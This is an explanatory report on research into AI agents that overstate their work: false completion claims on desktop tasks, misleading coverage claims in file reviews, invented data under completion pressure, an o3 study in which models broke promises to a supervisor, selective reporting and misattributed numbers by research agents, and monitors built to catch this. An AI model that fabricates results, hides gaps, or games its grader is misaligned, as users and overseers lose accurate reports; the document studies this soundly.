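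In a well-known example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody could have seen the mistake from its training scores. Similarly, an agent that had learned to announce completion would look honest until it was given a job too long or tedious to finish.

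The two explanations predict different things. If the reward was faulty, the training logs should contain false claims that scored well, and overclaiming should become more common as training continues. A grader that checked reports on the same tasks should reduce it. If the agent learned the wrong goal, the logs should contain hardly any false claims, and overclaiming should appear when tasks become harder than those used in training. A stricter grader on the same tasks would make little difference, because there would be so few false claims to penalize. The developer would have to add tasks that the agent often fails to finish.

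Developers hold the training logs, so outsiders can't make the most direct comparison. OpenAI's account of o3 supports the faulty-reward explanation, at least for that model. Both explanations can be true of one agent if its graders were weak on some tasks and other tasks were too easy to expose the problem.

An agent might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Such an agent would report honestly if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but overclaim if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could equally well produce related aims, such as being deployed. Greenblatt doubts that current agents have any single aim of this kind, and thinks much of their behaviour comes from a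 jumble of habits that did well in training.

### Testing the cause

To test directly whether training pressure causes overclaiming, researchers could train the same model twice on the same tasks, with graders that differ only in whether they check the agent's report. Smyth and colleagues did not test this and describe it as beyond the scope of their work. Other researchers have instead changed the prompt or the model's beliefs about its grader.

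*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that no agent could honestly complete. Three of the tasks asked for a substantive report from data that was missing or badly incomplete. In one, the file of sensor readings had column headings but no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, invented readings for machines that weren't in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

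The prompt in the main experiment forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or give up because of missing data. On each of the three missing-data tasks, the researchers ran every model three times with these instructions and three times without them.

| Outcome | With pressure to complete | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
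| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often agents made up data, but they hid it much less often. This fits the inequality, since a prompt that treats stopping as failure lowers the apparent value of an admission. The result is fairly good news for honest reporting, although the agents did not always label the made-up data clearly. Yang, Liu and Xu found that agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

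The drop in concealment looks solid for such a small experiment. Three of the runs without pressure disclosed the synthetic data only partially, and counting them as undisclosed would raise the concealment rate from 3.2% to 7.9%. The steady rate of synthetic data is weaker evidence than 63 runs would suggest, because with pressure the same six models made up data on the same two tasks in every round, so the repetitions added little. GPT-5.2 made up no data in any of its 18 runs, although the paper's abstract states that all seven models generated synthetic data in these scenarios.

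Yang, Liu and Xu conclude that training has left the models with a bias towards completing tasks, and that no prompt fully removes this bias. They may be right, but their experiment didn't vary the training, and even the milder prompt came with a task that required a report. An agent could instead have filled the gap because it read the request as permission to simulate.

*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) also varied the pressure in the prompt, using five levels across 36 tasks. Under the strongest pressure, the models' integrity scores ranged from 55.8 to 71.6, which the paper equates to a mistake in about one of every three decisions. Using larger models or more reasoning didn't reliably improve the scores, so greater ability alone probably won't solve the problem.

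Højmark and colleagues studied the role of training more directly. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks that presented certain claims about OpenAI as true. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt, because a model might recognise them there as a test.

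Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the early and late versions. In their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues report the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

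This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can cause dishonest behaviour. It also counts against the explanation that the models have a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means, since the rate of such behaviour would not then have fallen to 9%. In tests of coding style, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew over training, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later version had not simply become better at absorbing the invented documents. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about how their tasks were graded or overseen during some training of this kind.

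The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any invented documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewards finishing. This is consistent with it having already assumed that the grader does so. The early version complicates this interpretation because it broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents drew attention to honesty, whatever they claimed about the grader.

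They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. One, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had picked up a weaker tendency to cheat. Training that rewarded cheating seems to have made at least one model more attentive to what graders want. However, the tests measured preferences between coding styles, and nobody checked whether these models' reports on their own work had become less accurate.

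## How often do AI agents overstate their own work?

In tests published in 2026, AI agents falsely claimed success in anywhere from under 1% to 90% of the runs they failed. The lowest rate was in formal mathematics, where a program shows the agent whether its proof works, and the highest was in ordinary desktop tasks.

### Four measures

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 80. It claims success on those 80 and on 15 of the 20 it failed, and admits the other five failures. Before starting, it estimated its average chance of success at 95%.

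- Its claim precision is 80/95, or 84%.
- Its false-success rate over all runs is 15/100, or 15%.
- Its disclosure rate, the share of failed or incomplete runs in which the report makes the shortfall clear, is 5/20, or 25%.
- The gap between its predicted and actual success is 95 − 80, or 15 percentage points.

A user who has just been told that a task is done needs to know the agent's claim precision, the share of its success claims that are true. The disclosure rate, the share of its failures that it reports, is a better guide to how the agent behaves when it has bad news, because greater skill alone can't raise it. An agent that completes 95 of 100 tasks and claims success on all 100 has a claim precision of 95% and a disclosure rate of zero.

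### False claims on desktop tasks

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago, Intel Labs and Capital One ran two agents on the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks (*CURA*, 2026). They built the stronger agent around the model qwen3.7-plus. The weaker agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent had up to 100 steps per task.

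The stronger agent claimed success 331 times, and 64 of those claims were false, so its claim precision (the share of claims that were true) was 80.7%. The weaker agent claimed success 214 times, 118 of them falsely, for a precision of 44.9%.

The stronger agent, however, disclosed failure less often. It failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. Of the other seven runs, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. Kumar and colleagues count 142 declared failures for the weaker agent and conclude that greater capability improved the work but removed the willingness to report trouble.

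That conclusion goes too far. The two agents differ in their training and software as well as their ability. It is also unclear whether the 142 declarations were voluntary. The weaker agent made no claim of success in 147 runs, and 147 of its runs reached the step limit. If these are mostly the same runs, many of the "declared failures" may just have run out of steps. The stronger agent also turned down some tasks honestly. It checked whether each task was possible before starting, and refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. It attempted the other seven impossible tasks and falsely claimed success on all of them.

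The stronger agent often wrote about its difficulties while it worked. In one failed run, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" in its reasoning, then reported that it was done. Such phrases, including "going in circles", appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. Long runs deserved particular suspicion, since claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time and those made after more than fifty steps only 41%.

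These claims were false according to the benchmark's grader, but a claim can be false by that standard without contradicting the agent's record. A task counted as failed if it scored below 0.99 out of 1, so some false claims describe work that was nearly right. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, so its claim to be done may have been an honest mistake.

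Kumar and colleagues use these results to argue for their own product, a monitor that ignores what the agent says and watches what it does. At each step *t* the monitor combines six signals, including repeated changes of approach, unusual screen changes and the amount of text the model generates, into a score *S_t*. It then keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

Suspicious steps raise the total, and ordinary steps lower it towards zero. If the total crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so that at most 10% of them should trigger a false alarm. The monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. The agent itself caught no failures. However, the monitor missed every failure on document and media-player tasks, where the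 agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

### False claims in file reviews

In OverclaimBench, a set of file reviews, Smyth and colleagues compare each agent's report with the agent's own record rather than assess the quality of its work. The researchers, at Tara Research, the Mila institute and the company Cohere, tested twelve models from other developers. Each model had 20 attempts at each of five reviews: three of software containing 100 to 221 files, one of 240 mathematical proofs, and one of 519 planning documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

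Every collection fit within every proprietary model's context window, so those models could have read everything. Each agent was prompted to describe how it had scoped its review. A program then listed the files from which the agent had seen no unique lines, and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with that list.

The agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the untouched files, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. The agents disclosed the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

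| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed full coverage | Left the gap out | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
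| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

*Percentages are shares of each model's incomplete runs.*

Claude Opus 5 does best when both omissions and explicit falsehoods count, although it still misled the user in most of its incomplete reviews. If only explicit falsehoods counted, Grok-4.6 would look the most honest by a wide margin.

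In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw only 57% of the lines in the proofs but reported that it had read all 240. The benchmark counts this run as complete because the agent saw part of every file. In 17.8% of the runs that met this standard, the agent saw less than half of the lines. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading them all "in full". Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

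The false claims often concealed real faults. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that didn't mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%. Agents that disclosed the gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of these disclosures came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Their users did know, though, that part of the material had not been checked.

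Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models to test whether splitting up the work helps. They required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

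With subagents, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Among all 600 reviews in each condition, the misleading share fell from 46% to about 31%, because many more reviews were complete. The rise among incomplete reviews doesn't show that delegation makes a model less honest, since the reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents (only six for Claude Opus 5) may differ from those that were incomplete without them.

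The judge's verdicts were consistent, though that doesn't prove that a person would agree with them. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission.

The choice of tasks limits the results more than the judge does. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other kinds of work, because they used only five scenarios, all deliberately demanding. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Agents that recognised they were being tested might have behaved better than usual, in which case the true rates would be higher.

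### Blocked tasks

Guo and colleagues, led from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built a benchmark in which the agent can't do what the user asks, so it should admit this in every run. They gave eleven models 200 tasks of five types. They disabled the file-reading tool, supplied a file that didn't contain the answer, placed a readable decoy beside an unreadable file, withheld the download tool, or asked for a document that didn't exist.

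When the reading tool was disabled, Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 had the lowest failure rate, at 27.5%. Most models did worse when the file opened but lacked the information they needed. In the decoy tasks, GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without saying so 90% of the time, while Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct rarely did.

These rates describe what agents do once they are stuck, so they don't show how often agents get stuck on users' tasks. The models are also old by now. The format of some tasks may also have raised the rates, since Guo and colleagues kept requirements such as multiple-choice answers and found that concealment was much more common under strict formats. An agent that has to choose A, B, C or D has no obvious place to mention a broken tool. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

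The desktop tasks show that agents can make false claims even when their tools haven't been sabotaged. Smyth and colleagues also cite *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which detects "false success" on existing benchmarks by comparing an agent's claim of completion with the environment's final state.

### Predicted and actual success

An agent that overstates its work may be mistaken about how well it did. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict the success of their own work. The researchers, based at University College London, the company SevnAI and other institutions, had three models attempt 100 coding tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model examined the finished code change and estimated the probability that it was correct.

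They also tried a different prompt, which told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident, and looking for bugs reduced their overconfidence by about a third. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

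Lower estimates don't necessarily separate working changes from failed ones any better. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the average estimate by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for changes that didn't. A reader could get the same benefit by subtracting about 12 points from every estimate. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for changes that failed than for changes that worked, which suggests the reviewers had found real problems. But with so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

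The three models acting as ordinary reviewers could hardly tell successful changes from failed ones. Given one of each, they rated the successful change higher 58%, 51% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did slightly better when they estimated the chance of success before any work had started, perhaps because a plausible-looking change is reassuring.

Confidence also changed with the stage of the work. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged an unfinished attempt, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, which was below the actual success rate. When it judged a finished change, its average estimate was 61%. The mid-task drop didn't help identify failing attempts, since it was at least as large in attempts that went on to succeed.

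These estimates are a limited measure of honest reporting. They came from separate reviewers, so they don't show what the agent that did the work believed or would have told a user. The reviewers also had read-only access and couldn't run the tests. A developer under the same restrictions would probably be overconfident too, though perhaps not by 55 points.

### Accurate reports on formal proofs

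Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *AutoformBench*. The researchers, mostly at Meta, tested nine models from other companies on 341 theorems from advanced mathematics. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. They could run a build command at any time to check their proof, and had to end by reporting the task "solved" or "unsolved". A separate program then checked the proof in a clean copy of the files.

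Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 agreed with the grader. The other ten falsely claimed success, and no agent with a valid proof reported the problem as unsolved. Another 100 runs, nearly all by Claude Fable 5, had no recorded report.

Of the 3,069 runs, 1,369 failed, so the 99.7% agreement rate can't be explained by agents succeeding at almost everything. The table presents the experiments in comparable terms.

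| Experiment | Claim precision | False claims, share of all runs | False claims, share of failed or incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, stronger agent | 80.7% | 17.7% | 90.1% |
| Desktop tasks, weaker agent | 44.9% | 32.7% | about 48% |
| File reviews | at most 47.2% | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Formal proofs | at least 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

*The figure of 47.2% assumes that every agent that touched all the files also claimed to have done so. The figure of 99.4% assumes that all 100 missing reports came from successful runs.*

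The denominator therefore doesn't explain the contrast. The choice of models doesn't either, because several models did both the file reviews and the proofs, and the same model can report almost perfectly reliably on its proofs but unreliably on its reviews. Claude Opus 5 failed to prove 130 theorems and reported none of them as solved, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success on 1 of 189 failed proofs and full coverage in 48 of 75 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 140 and 34 of 59.

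Task design may explain part of the difference. An agent that must choose between "solved" and "unsolved" has to report an outcome, whereas an agent writing a review can avoid mentioning the files it didn't open. But the stronger desktop agent had a similar choice between a tool for declaring that it was done and one for declaring failure, and it never used the failure tool.

Arnal and colleagues also made it harder to admit failure. If an agent reported "unsolved" before using a tenth of its budget, the harness usually rejected the report with a message that the agent had not worked hard enough. This happened in 835 runs, and in 717 of them the agent never found a valid proof. Despite this pressure, there were only ten false claims in the whole experiment.

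The best explanation is how easily the agent can check its own work. The build command returns a clear pass or fail before the agent writes its report, and the agent knows or can easily find out that a proof is broken. On a desktop, the agent usually has to devise its own check. In one successful task it wrote code to confirm that an image had become brighter, but it wasn't required to. In a file review, the evidence is already in the agent's context, but no command shows that it has opened only 41 of 100 files.

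Checking could also have affected the agents' behavior earlier, if a Lean checker graded their proofs during training. AutoformBench can't separate these two explanations. A further test could give agents in the file reviews a command that lists the files they haven't opened. If they ran it, saw unopened files and still claimed to have reviewed every file, a lack of feedback wouldn't explain the false claim.

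Unfortunately for users, agents' reports are most accurate about results that users could easily check themselves, such as by rerunning a build, and least reliable about work that takes much longer to check, such as whether an agent really read 240 proofs.

### Evidence from ordinary use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use that Smyth and colleagues cite. It covers 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in those sessions.

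The 22.58% is the share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong that involved inaccurate reporting, not the share of all sessions. If one session in ten contained a single such episode, about 2.3% of sessions would contain an inaccurate report, and if half did, about 11% would. Either rate would be well below those in the file reviews, as one would expect if most everyday requests are shorter and easier to check. The finding does show that false reports are a common form of failure outside the laboratory.

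Developers now check whether their own models overstate their work. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe its tests of new models, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

These companies can examine far more real work than any outside researcher, but Greenblatt's doubts about how they assess their own models apply here too. A reader would need to know how many reports of finished work the company checked, how it chose them, and whether it counted the ones that left something out, to judge how far to trust such a report.

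## Are results reported by AI research agents reliable?

Papers written by AI research agents often misreport the work behind them, and a reader usually can't tell which ones do without seeing the logs.

A research agent starts with a scientific question, either given to it or of its own choosing. It proposes a hypothesis, chooses the data and a measure of success, writes the code, runs the experiments, decides which results to keep and reports them in a paper. Several of these choices can inflate the result. The agent can pick an easy dataset or a flattering measure, let test data leak into training, or drop the runs that went badly. Human researchers can do this too, but an agent can try many more variations in the same time, so it has more results to choose from.

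### Four tests on an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for these four faults. They made up a task so that the systems could not have memorised the answers in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject".

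In the first test, each system had to choose four of twenty randomly named and ordered datasets. The list showed a previous best score for each dataset, and easier datasets had higher scores. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty, and it took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of 945 runs. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the five difficulty levels when the scores were hidden. When they were shown, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

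To find out whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its twenty runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it generated, and some of its papers didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory made the same kind of substitution in two runs and disclosed neither. High scores on substituted data mislead readers about as much as high scores from training on the test data.

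In the third test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one version came out lower. A system that picked flattering numbers would report the higher one, but Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of its instructions. When the shape version came first, it reported only that version in all twenty runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than either version in 16 of 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but a result isn't much more trustworthy when its measure is chosen this arbitrarily than when it is chosen to flatter.

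The clearest fault was in how the systems selected experiments. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the validation set) and use a third part (the test set) only once, at the end. Both systems have an internal scoring step that selects which experiment to develop or report, and this step had access to the test results. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of twenty projects, with the training, validation and test scores all ranking the candidates in the same order, and ran the scoring step on them. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score.

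| System | Chose the best candidate, original scores | Chose the best candidate, test scores reversed | Chose the worst candidate, original scores | Chose the worst candidate, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

*"Best" and "worst" refer to training and validation scores. Each percentage is a share of 200 trials.*

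When a system uses test scores to help select an experiment, the selected experiment's score is too high on average, and the paper presents it as if the system had used the test set only once. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the designers gave the scoring step access to the test results. Hiding those results until the end would remove this bias.

Both systems date from 2025, and one toy task can't show how common these faults are in real research. But newer agents have selected favourable results even when they controlled the experiments.

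### Keeping the best runs

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published InnovationEval, David Owen's study of whether agents can automate AI research. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

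The transcripts make this case worse than that of Luo and colleagues' systems, whose designers built in the selection. An agent that knows it kept only the best runs can say so.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and a budget of $3,000 for each, and asked the original authors to review the results. Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers. One wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had also sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, but they gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

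Two papers are too few to generalise from, and the reviewers were judging attempts at their own research questions. The AI as Normal Technology article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts open-ended research with the narrow tasks on which agents have recently made progress, where success is easy to verify. An agent with a clear pass-or-fail target has fewer results to choose from when it writes its report.

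### What an auditor can detect

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them in the code and logs. They then gave an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

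The judge was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, which makes sense because the code shows what data the system trained on, and the paper may leave that out.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for a judge to reject papers on its own. With the logs and code, the judge caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose one paper in ten has a particular fault. Out of 1,000 papers, the judge would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be false alarms. A newer model would probably do better, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case accuracy on natural faults would be lower than 74%.

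Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research that an AI system carried out by itself. Developers don't always make these available. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with their code but only 38% with execution traces or random seeds, the starting numbers that let somebody repeat a run exactly.

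### Papers on open problems

The benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) applied this kind of audit to harder research. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to fifteen of their own papers, on subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist also listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all fifteen problems. They had no time limit and could be relaunched up to five times to improve their work.

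The agents' instructions included the judging criteria, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then examined each paper along with its code and logs. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Of the 21, GPT-6 Astra wrote eleven, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed.

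The pass rate looks so low partly because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. With about 18 criteria per submission, an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would see only about 40% of its papers pass. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21, but still none from the other six agents, which met between 54% and 67% of the criteria on average.

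In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them. The judge also found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 submissions. Luo and colleagues found that neither of their systems looked at test data, but that finding doesn't extend to every newer agent.

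Lee and colleagues read the agents' working logs for 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program to check whether its experiments were complete, but based the program on the schedule instead of the plan. The program therefore missed the four planned experiments that had never been scheduled and reported "41/41" runs complete. By contrast, the agents that reported accurately on formal proofs had a checker that somebody else had written.

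The researchers also found that agents in 34 of the 64 submissions noticed an unmet requirement and reported it instead of fixing it. This shows poor persistence but isn't dishonest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its target for learning from few examples and done worse on three other materials, then based its paper on those results.

Human-written papers didn't go through the same check, so nobody knows how many would pass, though probably not all would. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues checked roughly 250,000 published statistics in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Into the Unknown* itself says in one passage that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity check, but its results table shows three such agents. The passage apparently survived from an earlier draft.

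### Invented or misattributed?

People often describe failures like these as fabrication. *MLR-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark in which agents wrote machine learning papers on their own ideas, encouraged this description by reporting "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. That figure includes results made invalid by mistakes as well as invented ones. Lee and colleagues cite it, as do Alfaqeeh and colleagues, but neither summary gives the number of cases.

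Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate the two using the published files from *Into the Unknown*. They first sorted the official judge's verdicts by type of criterion. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether they matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In typical failures, an agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when it had run nine.

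The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files contain this value for the result described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |

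Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, the researchers estimated this share at 81%. They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as the average error.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it seems, because these files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers shifted 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, making them wrong, about 87% still matched something in the files. At that rate, about 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers would match by coincidence if the agents had invented them all, and 47 did match. Invented numbers might match less often than shifted ones, which lie close to reported results by construction.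 But the count alone can't show whether the agents misattributed the numbers or invented them.

The individual cases are more convincing. One agent credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992, which was the final fidelity of the baseline it was meant to beat. Others reported the result of a single run as the average of three. Coincidence is a poor explanation for errors like these, so misattribution is clearly common, even if its exact share is uncertain. (One "wrong source" match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks a lot more like chance.)

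A "not found" result also doesn't prove that a number was fabricated. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and others seem to be figures that an agent calculated while writing and never saved.

The labels are reasonably reliable. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%. But when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The true number of unsupported results may therefore be somewhat higher.

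### Tracing a number to its experiment

An automatic search for a reported number in the agent's files is not a reliable check, because unsupported numbers can match unrelated values, as the shifted numbers did. In the researchers' samples, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. For example, one agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

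Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether the surrounding words fit. It collects the set of meaningful words *C* around the number in the paper, such as a table's row and column labels, and the set *E* that labels each matching entry in the result files. It then scores the overlap:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\;\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words across both sets. Suppose the sentence in the paper has eight meaningful words and the file entry has four. If they share three, there are nine different words, and the score is 3/(3 × √8), about 0.35. If they share only one, the score is about 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12.

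A number can also pass by luck, especially in a file full of similar results. The checker therefore repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are copies of the number with the last digits changed. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if its score reaches the threshold and is higher than every decoy's score.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the checker's rules before labelling any numbers, so they couldn't have tuned the rules to the labels, although they later corrected which files the checker searched. In the submissions they set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

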